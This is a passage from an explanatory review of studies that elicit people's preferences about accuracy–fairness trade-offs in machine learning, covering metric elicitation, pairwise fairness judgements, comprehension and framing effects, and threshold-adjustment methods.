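*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of metric elicitation on real people. Ten participants chose between systems for diagnosing breast cancer. The test didn't include groups or fairness weights, so the procedure only had to learn how bad each participant considered a missed cancer compared with a false alarm.

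With two kinds of error, that ratio determines the best threshold. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm should want the system to flag every patient with at least a 1 in 8 chance of cancer. The procedure could therefore search for the threshold each person liked best. It stopped when the remaining range was no wider than .05, which took at most 15 comparisons.

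Six of the ten participants appeared to consider a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. For the other four, the ratio ranged from about 1.8 to 31. To check these results, the researchers asked each participant to choose one system from each of 15 more randomly picked pairs. The learned preferences predicted more than 85% of the choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth.

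Ali and colleagues point out that they had nothing to compare this result with. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) describes how the study generated the extra pairs, which makes a rough comparison possible. The pairs came from a small circle of possible results, with every direction of difference equally likely. For someone who thinks a missed cancer is six times as bad as a false alarm, always picking the system that misses fewer cancers would give the right answer about 95% of the time, and always picking the more accurate system would do so about 80% of the time. So the check is weak evidence that the procedure found each person's ratio, rather than just detecting that nearly everyone worries more about missed cancers.

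The interviews afterwards give better support for asking people to compare models. All ten participants knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, and they agreed that comparing two systems was easier. Hiranandani noticed that people seemed to take longer when two systems were close, though nobody timed them. This fits the assumption that mistakes happen mostly on close pairs. All ten participants were in their twenties and had at least started graduate school.

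A larger and more recent study included fairness but did not adapt its questions to people's answers. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) analysed a December 2022 survey in which 837 US workers on Mechanical Turk each made 20 choices between two models for matching applicants to jobs. Participants saw the race, level of expertise and hiring outcome of ten imaginary applicants, along with each model's predictions. Yokota and Nakao then estimated how much weight each person gave to four measures of performance and three of fairness, and sorted people with similar weights into five clusters.

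The 89% of participants in the two largest clusters showed no clear preference for or against any of the fairness measures. One of these clusters favoured specificity, the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly predicts will not be hired. The other favoured precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. The three small clusters, 92 people in total, had definite views about fairness but disagreed with each other. One favoured equal opportunity and cared little for demographic parity, and another did the reverse.

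The study collected so little information about each person that a weak preference for fairness could easily look like none, so we can't conclude that nine in ten people don't care about fairness. Twenty answers are very few for estimating seven weights, especially when the measures overlap. Yokota and Nakao note that they could hardly tell a preference for equal opportunity from a preference for approving more of the people who were actually hired. They also chose their questions at random, and Srivastava and colleagues had found that random questions of this kind reveal far less than carefully chosen ones.

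The sample also raises doubts about either the recruitment or the answers, because almost 95% of participants said they had experience developing machine learning models, which is hard to believe of ordinary survey workers. Yokota and Nakao draw the more cautious lesson that averaging everyone's weights could erase the views of a minority who care about fairness. This lesson doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

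### Using a preference again

Once a bank has learned someone's weights, it can apply them to any new set of models, even one built from different data. This is the main advantage over asking which of today's models the person likes best. Hiranandani and colleagues add that the person must believe the context and the trade-offs are the same.

There is limited evidence on how often that condition holds. Bosri and colleagues compared answers about several trade-offs across prison, insurance, mortgage and hiring scenarios. Answers differed significantly for only two trade-offs, both between fairness and privacy. For one of these, which concerned how much an outsider could infer about the training data as a whole, answers differed significantly in four of the six pairs of scenarios. But different people answered in each scenario, so similar averages do not show that any one person would give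 the same answer about a mortgage and a prison sentence.

If the bank only wants to choose among the models it already has, it needs much less information. Of the five invented models compared earlier, four were on the Pareto front, with accuracies of 84%, 83%, 79% and 72%. For anyone with a constant trade-off weight, two questions are enough. The bank first asks them to choose between the 83% and 79% models. If they choose the 83% model, it asks them to compare that with the 84% model. Otherwise, it asks them to compare the 79% model with the 72% one. The model they choose in the second comparison is the one they prefer overall, and both questions involve only models the bank could actually use.

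## Learning a person's view of fairness from individual cases

A person who compares two models has to weigh several error rates at once. It may be much easier to look at two loan applicants and say that both should get the same decision. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) built a method on this idea in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They believe that people often can't explain what they mean by fairness but can recognise fair or unfair treatment in a specific case.

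### Judging pairs of people

In this method, a person sees two applicants, say Alice and Bob, and picks one of four answers:

- The model should treat them alike.
- Alice should do at least as well as Bob.
- Bob should do at least as well as Alice.
- The model may treat them differently.

Every answer except the last restricts the model. If M is the probability that the model approves an applicant, "Alice should do at least as well as Bob" becomes

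$$M(\text{Bob}) - M(\text{Alice}) \le \gamma,$$

where γ is a tolerance that someone sets in advance. With a γ of .1, Bob may have an 80% chance of approval and Alice 70%, but not 80% and 50%. "Treat them alike" applies the same limit in both directions. A program then looks for the most accurate model that respects all the restrictions.

A few pairs that are hard to satisfy could make an accurate model impossible, so a second tolerance, η, lets the model exceed γ on some pairs as long as the average excess is at most η. At 80% and 50%, the difference is .3, which exceeds γ by .2. If the person answered questions about ten such orderings and the model violated only this one, the average excess would be .02, so the model would be acceptable for any η of .02 or more.

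This is a form of individual fairness that does not require anyone to measure how similar Alice and Bob are. The person can also ask for the two to be ranked in a particular order, which the original rule does not allow.

The answers concern only how two people are treated relative to each other. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s. He said the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. Similarly, a model that denies loans to both Alice and Bob treats them alike even if both would have repaid, and only the goal of accuracy counts against those refusals.

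### What the guarantee covers

In each round, the program builds the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties for broken restrictions, and then raises the penalties on the restrictions that this model broke most. The final result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, so each applicant has a probability of approval rather than a fixed answer.

Jung and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best model that meets the restrictions, and exceeds the tolerances only slightly. The proof assumes that the program solves each round's problem perfectly. For the 5,829 COMPAS records they used, their formula requires about 190 million rounds to guarantee an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible and differences within about 5 points of the limit. In practice the program did far better than this worst case, typically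 settling after about 1,000 rounds.

A second theorem covers people who are not in the data. If the person judges enough randomly chosen pairs, and there are enough records, the model will break that person's restrictions about as often among new people as among those in the data. The numbers required are large, and the formula gives no guarantee with the 50 pairs that each participant in the study judged.

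### Forty-three students and the COMPAS records

The 43 participants, all undergraduates, saw pairs of defendants described by age, sex, race, criminal history and the severity of the current charge, but not whether they had reoffended. One sample question paired a 25-year-old white man who had six prior offences with a 29-year-old Black man who had ten, both charged with felonies. The students received no guidance on what fairness meant. They said only whether the model should treat the two people equally, so the study did not test the answers that put one person ahead of the other.

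The program built a separate series of models for each student, with γ ranging from 0 (identical predictions for every pair the student had marked) to 1 (no restriction). Without restrictions, the best model was about 68% accurate. For some students, the program could greatly reduce unequal treatment with only a slight loss of accuracy. For others, it could do no better than mix the most accurate model with random guesses, so each step towards equal treatment lowered accuracy by the same amount, down to about 50%.

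That lowest figure is odd, because a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend treats every pair alike and is still right 54% of the time (about 46% of the defendants reoffended). Either the program missed the best model for the most demanding students or the published figure is a rough approximation.

Students who marked more pairs tended to get less accurate models (a correlation of .69), but the number of pairs explained only part of the variation. With γ at .3, accuracy varied by nearly 8 points among students with about 16 restrictions each. The correlation with the error rate was weaker (.49) for the number of pairs in which only one person had reoffended. Jung and colleagues had expected this number to matter most, because equal predictions for such a pair must be partly wrong. So neither count is a good predictor of how much accuracy a model will lose by following a person's view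 of fairness.

The researchers also pooled all 1,432 restrictions, set γ to 0, and used η to let the program choose which restrictions to relax. The program could match the accuracy of the unrestricted model while violating the average restriction by about 25%. The researchers conclude that roughly a quarter of the restrictions caused all the conflict with accuracy, but moderate violations of many restrictions could also produce that average.

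Enforcing the students' views more strictly also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, and had a weaker relationship with the gaps between other racial groups. A model that has to treat the two people in many pairs alike makes more uniform predictions about everyone, and that alone can shrink gaps between groups. The narrower gap therefore does not show that the students had equal error rates in mind.

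### Marking decisions as unfair

The students judged pairs without seeing any model's decisions, while people in the loan studies by Taka and colleagues reacted to decisions a model had made. That model used 49 facts about each applicant, including gender, age and marital status.

In the first study, 58 people without a background in AI had 20 minutes to look through up to 1,000 applications. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model gave to each fact. They could not see how their feedback affected the model.

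The researchers then added the marked applications to the training data. They changed refusals marked unfair to approvals, changed approvals marked unfair to refusals, and left decisions marked fair unchanged. They tried three versions, one with all the marks, one with only the "unfair" marks, and one with all the marks and the new weights. They built each version for all participants combined and for each participant separately.

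The version with only the "unfair" marks had the largest loss of accuracy, from 66.6% to 65.0%. It changed the main group measures as follows:

| Measure (ideal value) | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest approval rate divided by highest (1) | .76 → .77 | .65 → .68 | .46 → .47 |
| Gap in true positive rates (0) | .14 → .14 | .23 → .19 | .39 → .38 |
| Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates (0) | .15 → .14 | .27 → .24 | .43 → .43 |
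| Gap in predictive parity (0) | .02 → .03 | .04 → .04 | .07 → .08 |

The first three measures improved slightly for every attribute, though some of the changes are too small to show after rounding. Predictive parity got worse for all three attributes. A fifth group measure, conditional demographic disparity, stayed close to zero. Both measures of individual fairness got slightly worse. One checks whether an applicant gets the same decision as the five most similar applicants, and the other, the Theil index, measures inequality between individuals.

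The other two versions lost less accuracy. The one that used all the marks ended at 66.1%, and the one that also used the weights ended at 65.5%. But the third measure in the table got slightly worse in both, for marital status in the first and for age in the second.

None of these changes made much practical difference. After the feedback, the age group with the lowest approval rate was still approved less than half as often as the group with the highest. Taka and colleagues did not compare their results with a model retrained on randomly chosen reversals, so it is hard to tell how much of the small effect came from the participants' judgements.

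Of the 49 people who changed any weights, 39 changed the weight on whether the applicant owned a car, lowering it by 63% on average. They reduced the weight on gender by 73%, but on average they increased the weights on age, marital status and income. People who gave age more weight evidently did not think fairness meant ignoring every protected characteristic. Taka and colleagues suggest that many participants were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan.

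### Feedback with visible effects

Participants in the first study couldn't see how their feedback changed the model, so the researchers ran a second study with 66 people and a new model. This time the model retrained after each piece of feedback, and the screen showed its new accuracy, approval rates and error gaps. Participants could still change the weights and could now undo their last change, but they could mark decisions only as unfair.

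If visible effects helped people improve the model, the combined results should have been better than before. They were mostly worse:

| | Original model | "Unfair" marks only | "Unfair" marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Approval ratio, gender | .85 | .83 | .78 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | .71 | .75 | .69 |
| Approval ratio, age | .68 | .63 | .53 |
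| Average error gap, gender | .14 | .16 | .20 |
| Average error gap, marital status | .24 | .23 | .24 |
| Average error gap, age | .34 | .39 | .42 |
| Counterfactual fairness, gender | .88 | .89 | .88 |
| Counterfactual fairness, marital status | .92 | .93 | .94 |
| Counterfactual fairness, age | .85 | .84 | .85 |

The approval ratio and the average error gap are the first and third measures from the previous table. Each counterfactual fairness row shows the share of applicants whose prediction does not depend on that row's attribute. Taka and colleagues still regard the results for gender as fair because the approval ratio stayed above .8, but it fell to .78 when the weights were included. The version with weights was less accurate than the original and had a lower approval ratio for all three attributes, so the original was the better choice for anyone who cared only about accuracy and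 the approval ratio.

The participants may not have cared about those measures. Before they started, 31 of the 66 said people should receive the same treatment whether or not the law protects them, which is closest to counterfactual fairness. Another 25 chose a principle about groups, and nine chose similar treatment for similar people. The screen showed group measures but not counterfactual fairness, which started high and changed little.

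Combining everyone's feedback also hid some of the gains in the personal models. On average, these models had a smaller error gap and higher counterfactual fairness for age than the original model, but they were slightly worse for gender on every measure. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones and sometimes gave opposite answers.

### Unfair or simply wrong

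When someone marks a loan refusal as unfair, they may mean that the model discriminated or that the applicant would have repaid. The two complaints call for different changes. A bank can correct a mistake about one applicant without treating any group differently, whereas discrimination may affect many other applicants. A developer who treats every "unfair" mark as a complaint about discrimination will misread some of them, though Taka and colleagues think it unhelpful to separate the two meanings because people hold several ideas of fairness at once.

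An interviewer can ask which one the person meant. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) combined interviews with an interface for exploring a model's predictions about child maltreatment. Participants examined individual cases, compared pairs of cases, and considered standard group fairness criteria with explanations, while an interviewer asked about their reasoning.

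Twelve participants, all parents or social workers, looked at 14 pairs of cases. They all agreed about only one pair. Some took "unfair" to mean "wrong", and the amount of information overwhelmed some of them. The interviews let participants explain the principles behind their answers, which they could not have done just by marking pairs.

The study is limited evidence of what people in the child welfare system want. The cases were synthetic, and three of the eight participants in the social worker group reported no social work experience. The interface also assumed that a model would make predictions. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), asked people affected by such tools whether agencies should use them at all.

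### Cases compared with whole models

Judging cases requires less technical knowledge than comparing models, because the person reads about people instead of error rates. Participants in the second loan study still rated the task as mentally demanding, and in 17 comments they complained of too much information or too little time. None of these studies gave the same people both kinds of task, so there is no direct evidence on which one captures their views better.

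Judging individual cases lets people raise concerns that they can't express by choosing between two models, such as the objection to using car ownership. It also lets them correct for biased records. A student who thinks that police arrest Black people too readily can ask that a Black defendant with ten prior offences be treated the same as a white defendant with six. Someone comparing two models by their error rates can't make this correction, because the rates come from arrest records.

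The main weakness is that each student judged only 50 of the about 17 million possible pairs of the 5,829 COMPAS records. Their answers directly restrict the model only for those pairs, and affect other defendants only because the model has to apply the same rule to everyone.

One way around this is to let people change the rule itself. *FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that approximates a neural network with a decision tree, which users can read and edit. In the paper's example, a simulated clinic sometimes refuses women cancer screening. A user can delete the rule behind those refusals but keep the one that uses gender to choose between breast and prostate screening. The tool then relabels the training data to match the edited tree and retrains the network, so a single edit can affect every patient the rule covers. However, Möhrlein and colleagues have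 not tested the tool with users. It also has no built-in fairness measures, so users can check the result only by inspecting a new tree.

A person's prejudice can also enter the model. Suppose a bank approves ten applicants from each group, all equally likely to repay, and a biased judge objects to one approval in the regular group and four in the protected group. The judge then agrees with 90% of the bank's approvals in the regular group and 60% in the protected group. A developer who tried to close that gap would refuse more applicants from the protected group.

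In *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, Telukunta and Nadendla (2023) propose asking people only whether they agree with a model's decisions, and using the answers in place of recorded outcomes. They show that this is enough to calculate exactly whether the model is right equally often in each group, by the person's own standard, but not enough to calculate equal opportunity exactly when there are more than two possible outcomes. For example, someone who disagrees with a risk score of 8 out of 10 might have preferred any of the other nine scores, so the researchers can only estimate the gap between groups.

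In the 2021 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues respond to the worry about biased judges by treating bias and fairness as subjective here. They say that the method should produce a model that the people consulted consider unbiased, and that anyone who wants a more neutral standard should take care over whom they consult and how. That answer is consistent, but it does not protect an applicant whom those people judge unfairly. Bad feedback is also hard to screen out because, as Taka and colleagues point out, whether feedback counts as bad depends on which fairness measure the developer uses to check it.

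Judging cases also doesn't show how much accuracy a person would give up. The students never learned how their restrictions affected accuracy, and the researchers chose the values of γ. Metric elicitation estimates this trade-off but takes the form of the fairness criterion as given. A bank could use both, first asking a person which applicants the model should treat alike, then building models with several values of γ and asking the same person to choose among them. A student whose restrictions had pushed accuracy close to that of a coin toss could then decide whether to keep them all.

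## Whether people understand the choice and whether the question shapes the answer

Each of these methods produces a setting that a bank could present as what people want. For that to be true, people must have understood the choice, and they should give much the same answer when asked in a different way.

### Understanding the criteria

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure how well people understand fairness criteria. Participants in its two online surveys read a rule that stated a fairness criterion in everyday words. The first survey used three scenarios (hiring, employee awards and judging a student art project), and the second used only hiring. For example, the hiring rule for demographic parity required women to make up the same share of job offers as of applicants. Participants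 then answered nine questions, such as whether the hiring rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't).

In the first survey, which covered only demographic parity, 147 people answered an average of 6.2 questions correctly. In the second, 349 people each saw one of four rules and averaged 53%, after the researchers had dropped questions that worked badly. That is a poor result because seven of the nine original questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, so people could get many right by guessing.

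People scored lowest on a rule that required employers to turn down equal shares of qualified men and women. Several participants could not see why an employer would turn down a qualified person. The rule is mathematically the same as equal opportunity, which requires employers to hire equal shares of qualified men and women. Describing the rule in terms of hiring may make it easier to follow, but the survey did not test that wording.

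Some people also used their own idea of fairness instead of the rule they were given. In the first survey, 57 of 146 participants said they had done this at least partly, and they scored much lower than the rest. Participants who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The second survey found the same pattern, but very weakly (a correlation of about .11). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see what is lost by applying it. They also worry that the people who understand least may be the least likely to protest. Public approval of a fairness criterion is therefore weak evidence if nobody has checked what people thought it meant.

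### Finding a bias without understanding the measure

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested understanding with a working dashboard, FairAware, which shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. It reports four fairness measures for each group and combines them into an overall score, and users can use sliders to set how much each measure counts. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, and the researchers had planted biases in it.

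The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, they had to find the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice, set the sliders to match their own view of fairness, and investigate the causes of the bias they had found.

On the first task, 42 of the 70 participants named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women, and four named the wrong group. But participants did badly on a separate test of whether they understood the measures and the overall score, with a median result of 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Participants who understood more were no better at finding the worst-off group, probably because the dashboard displays the scores and a user only has to look for the lowest.

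Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (.51) than with their test results (.26). Seven people named the page on causes as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them used it for its intended task. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

Only time spent on the task significantly predicted whether people found the right group. More time may help, or careful people may take longer. Setting the sliders is harder than finding the lowest score, because people who don't know what a measure means can't sensibly decide how much it should count.

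Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension checks into such tools and, when setting a shared policy, giving more weight to the views of people who understand the measures. The checks are useful when a wrong answer triggers an explanation. Using them to weight people's views is harder to defend. In the second survey by Saha and colleagues, people with a degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school, so weighting by comprehension would give less educated people less say, on average, though biased systems may harm them most. Mourali and colleagues' follow-up, which kept only people who passed a comprehension test, has a milder version of this problem.

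### When guidance changes the criterion

Even people who understand the options may choose differently when someone guides them through the choice. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested this with 109 science and engineering students in a Zurich laboratory. The students read about an employment agency that uses a model to decide which unemployed people get job coaching. The model selected 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers.

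One group of 54 students picked directly from four criteria for comparing Black and white job seekers. Three were equal accuracy, demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the fourth compared the share of all job seekers who get coaching and then find a job.

The other 55 students reached a criterion in two steps. They first decided who counts as benefiting: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone whose outcome the model predicts correctly. Then they decided whether to compare benefits among all job seekers or only among those who would find a job after coaching. According to the instructions, some people might prefer the narrower comparison because coaching costs money. Each combination of answers led to one of the same four criteria.

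The published totals imply these choices:

| Criterion | Direct choice | Guided choice | Guided choice if students picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 (35%) | 6 (11%) | 17% |
| Demographic parity | 14 (26%) | 8 (15%) | 17% |
| Equal opportunity | 17 (31%) | 31 (56%) | 50% |
| Equal share coached and then employed | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) | 17% |

Equal accuracy went from the most popular criterion to the least popular, and support for equal opportunity rose by 25 percentage points. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the criterion in the last row because they consider it the best match for comparing the average benefit to each group. They report a z-score of 3.28 for the increase in its support, but the z-score calculated from the counts is only about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The shift towards equal opportunity is better supported,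 with a z-score of about 2.6.

The last column suggests an explanation for that shift. Three of the six possible combinations of answers lead to equal opportunity, because anyone who compares only people who would find a job ends up there, whatever they said about benefits. Students who answered both questions at random would therefore end up with equal opportunity half the time. Kandul and colleagues found that the guided choices did not differ significantly from this random pattern (p = .64). The students may well have thought hard about their answers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of ethical reflection from the effect of how the answers were matched to the options. A comparison group that answered the same two questions without the ethical explanation would help separate them.

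After choosing a criterion, students calculated the gap under it and rated how fair the agency's decisions were, with everyone rating the same decisions. Those who had chosen equal accuracy, where the gap was 5 points, gave an average of 4.2 out of 7. Those who had chosen the last criterion in the table, where the gap was 23 points, gave 2.5. The ratings may differ partly because different kinds of students chose each criterion, but an agency could probably make its model look fairer without changing it by steering people towards a criterion with a small gap. Kandul and colleagues consider their own guidance beneficial but warn that others could use such guidance to manipulate people.

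### Charts and labels

Presentation can matter even when the options stay the same. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, participants chose between an investment model that paid men and women equally and a biased one that paid more on average. They chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when the returns were shown as text and 34.8% when they were shown as bar charts. In a second experiment, with only two sizes of bias, the difference was small and in the opposite direction (41.0% for text and 42.7% for charts), so designers can't rely on text to make people favour fairness.

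Labels had a larger effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". They chose the fair model 38% of the time without a warning, 54% when the warning was above the biased model, and 25% when it was above the fair model, where it was false. The returns were on the screen, so participants could have seen that the warning was wrong.

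### What a slider's range and starting point do

In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues set out to study the effect of a tool's design directly. They developed an interactive tool that reduces the choice to setting risk thresholds. People move a threshold, as in the example of the bank with twenty applicants, and see how competing fairness criteria change. A threshold is easier to grasp than a trade-off weight because it determines who gets a loan.

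The project examines which settings on the Pareto front people consider fair and whether the tool's design can change their answer. Wharton's Mack Institute lists it as a funded research proposal, and the researchers do not appear to have published results yet.

Any such control needs a range, which can affect the result a great deal. Suppose a slider sets the trade-off weight for the four invented models on the Pareto front. The table shows how much of the slider's length selects each model:

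| Range of weights | 84% accurate, gap 18 | 83% accurate, gap 9 | 79% accurate, gap 4 | 72% accurate, gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11% | 69% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 to 5 | 2% | 14% | 31% | 53% |

Someone who wants a compromise might put the slider in the middle. The middle of the first slider is a weight of 0.5, which selects the 83% model, while the middle of the second is 2.5, which selects the 72% model. People with a trade-off weight below 1 would get the same model from both sliders if they knew their weight, but few people do. The difference between the bail and loan scenarios in Bansak and Paulson's survey suggests that ranges influence people.

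A slider for fairness tolerance has a related problem because, as Luo and colleagues note, a scale from 0 to 100% means different things for different metrics. With a threshold of .55 for everyone, the bank's gap is 10 points for demographic parity and 23 for equal opportunity. At a tolerance of 15 points, the model would therefore pass under demographic parity but fail under equal opportunity.

The slider also needs a starting position, and some people will leave it there. They may agree with the default, assume that an expert chose it, or not know how to change it. Verheyden and colleagues asked participants to explain how they had set their sliders, partly because an untouched slider could mean any of these things. A developer can measure the effect of the default by starting each person at a random position. If people who start near "more accurate" also finish nearer to it, the default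 has influenced their answers. A slider with no marked starting position makes everyone choose, but it can't ensure that they understand the choice.

### Two readings of these effects

These effects could mean that people have no settled preference before someone asks, and instead form one from whatever the question makes prominent. If so, there may be no true trade-off weight to measure, even with a better procedure.

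Alternatively, people may have real values but need information and help to apply them. If so, an answer that changes after a good explanation would be closer to the person's considered view. The experiment by Tong and colleagues fits this reading. Participants changed their judgements when they learned how well separate models worked for each race, which is relevant to whether anyone is at fault for a difference in accuracy. The false warning fits the first reading better, because it changed people's choices without giving them any true information about the models.

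Both could be right, but about different people or about different questions asked of the same person. Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish between them.

If guidance helps people find their real view, they should still hold it weeks later, when the guidance is gone. The surveys on accuracy and fairness described so far did not retest people in this way, so the nearest evidence comes from other moral choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answer on easy pairs, but on controversial ones they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people, with more changes on harder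 pairs.

These rates matter for procedures that narrow down a trade-off weight, because the questions get harder as the two models become almost equally appealing. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the chance that they do so on all seven questions of a short search is only about 35%. A slip near the end would do little harm, but an early one does more. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not match their later preferences.

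People also change their ratings on a scale when asked again. According to *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), a third of people in a Berlin study changed their answer by at least two points when they rated their willingness to take financial risks a second time on a scale from 0 to 10. In a US survey, 41% changed their answer to a four-level question about investment risk between 2007 and 2009, although the financial crisis probably gave some of them a good reason to do so.

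Someone with a real preference may still change their answer because they are tired, nearly indifferent, or persuaded by further thought. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that people also need to explain their reasons. Stable answers don't prove that a preference is real, because people may remember what they said last time and repeat it.

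Researchers could ask each person to set a slider, compare pairs of models and judge individual cases, in random order. The person's answers should move closer together as they learn more if better information reveals a real view, but stay apart if each format creates its own preference. Researchers could then show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by.

Participants in the Zurich and investment experiments were not affected by the models they chose. Paying people according to the returns of their chosen investment model would give them a reason to care about performance, but any unfairness would still harm someone else. An experiment could attach real consequences to both performance and fairness by also having each person's choice determine what other participants earn, and telling people this before they choose.

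## Building a model whose balance can be changed after training

Once a person states a preference, a developer has to produce a model that matches it. Older methods fix the balance during training, so anyone who changes their mind has to wait for a new model. Some newer methods train a model once and leave the balance adjustable.

### Penalties and constraints

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. One way to include fairness is to add a penalty:

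$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + A \times \text{fairness gap}.$$

A larger A gives the gap more weight. Developers can instead use a constraint, under which the training program looks for the lowest prediction loss among models whose gap is at most some tolerance δ. The developer chooses δ before training and learns the model's accuracy afterwards, whereas with a penalty the size of the gap is unknown until training is done.

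A developer can't use a person's trade-off weight directly as A, because the prediction loss differs from accuracy. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is higher for more confident mistakes. If an applicant repays, a predicted repayment probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss and one of 40% adds 0.9, although a lender with a 50% threshold would wrongly refuse the applicant in both cases. So the developer has to train models with several values of A, measure each one's accuracy and gap, and apply the person's weight to those measurements.

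The penalty often uses a substitute for the gap in approval rates too, because approval rates jump whenever a score crosses the threshold, while training works best with quantities that change smoothly. *You Only Debias Once* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises the difference between the groups' average scores. This can miss a real gap in approval rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores .5, while half of the other group scores .1 and half scores .9. The averages are equal, so the penalty is zero, but a threshold of .55 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

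Penalties can also miss some models on the Pareto front. Suppose a developer could build three models: one 84% accurate with a gap of 18 points, one 80.5% accurate with a gap of 9, and one 79% accurate with a gap of 4. Anyone with a trade-off weight below about .36 prefers the 84% model, and anyone with a higher weight prefers the 79% model. No weight selects the 80.5% model, but a tolerance of 10 points for the gap does.

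### Moving the thresholds

Both methods require retraining for each new setting. Adjusting the thresholds of a finished model does not. For demographic parity, Sakata and Fukuchi use a result from earlier research: if the scores are correct probabilities, the most accurate rule within a given tolerance has a separate threshold for each group. A single number, t, sets both thresholds. If s is a group's share of all applicants, they are

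$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2s_{\text{high}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2s_{\text{low}}},$$

where "high" is the group that the unadjusted model approves more often. When t is 0, both thresholds are .5, which gives the highest accuracy. (A bank that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would start higher.) With two equally large groups and a t of .1, the thresholds become .6 and .4. Applicants from the first group who score between .5 and .6 lose their loans, and applicants from the second who score between .4 and .5 gain them.

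The formula comes from comparing how refusing an applicant affects accuracy and the group's approval rate. If an applicant has a 58% chance of repaying, approving them is correct 58% of the time and refusing them is correct 42% of the time, so refusing them loses 0.16 correct decisions on average. For a probability of η, the loss is 2η − 1. Among N applicants, the refusal lowers overall accuracy by (2η − 1)/N and the group's approval rate by 1/(sN). If someone would give up t points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point, the refusal is worthwhile when 2η − 1 < t/s, that is, when η < ½ + t/(2s).

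So t is a trade-off weight. Someone willing to give up a tenth of a point of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point should want thresholds of .6 and .4 in this example, unless the gap closes before the thresholds move that far. By the same derivation, a smaller group's threshold moves further because each decision has a larger effect on that group's approval rate. If the group with more approvals makes up 80% of applicants, each decision in the smaller group changes its approval rate by four times as much as a decision in the larger group changes that group's rate, and a t of .1 gives thresholds of about .56 and .25.

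If the person states a tolerance instead, a program has to find the smallest t that meets it. The gap can only shrink or reverse as t rises, so the program can use binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step like the earlier search for λ. Suppose the gap starts at 18 points, falls by 1.3 points for every .01 added to t, and must not exceed 5 points:

| Step | t tested | Thresholds | Gap (points) | Next step |
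|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .75 / .25 | −14.5 | Lower t |
| 2 | .125 | .63 / .38 | 1.8 | Lower t |
| 3 | .0625 | .56 / .44 | 9.9 | Raise t |
| 4 | .0938 | .59 / .41 | 5.8 | Raise t |
| 5 | .1094 | .61 / .39 | 3.8 | Lower t |
| 6 | .1016 | .60 / .40 | 4.8 | Lower t |

The negative gap in step 1 means that the other group now has the higher approval rate. In step 2 the gap is within the tolerance, but a smaller t might also meet the tolerance and lose less accuracy. After six steps, t must be between .094 and .102.

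Equal opportunity needs a different formula. If the groups are the same size and half of each would repay, that formula gives thresholds of about .63 and .42 when t is .1.

The method has two main weaknesses. If the scores are not correct probabilities, the rule may refuse the wrong people and lose more accuracy than necessary. The bank must also know each applicant's group and use it in the decision, which discrimination law may forbid.

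### One model for many settings

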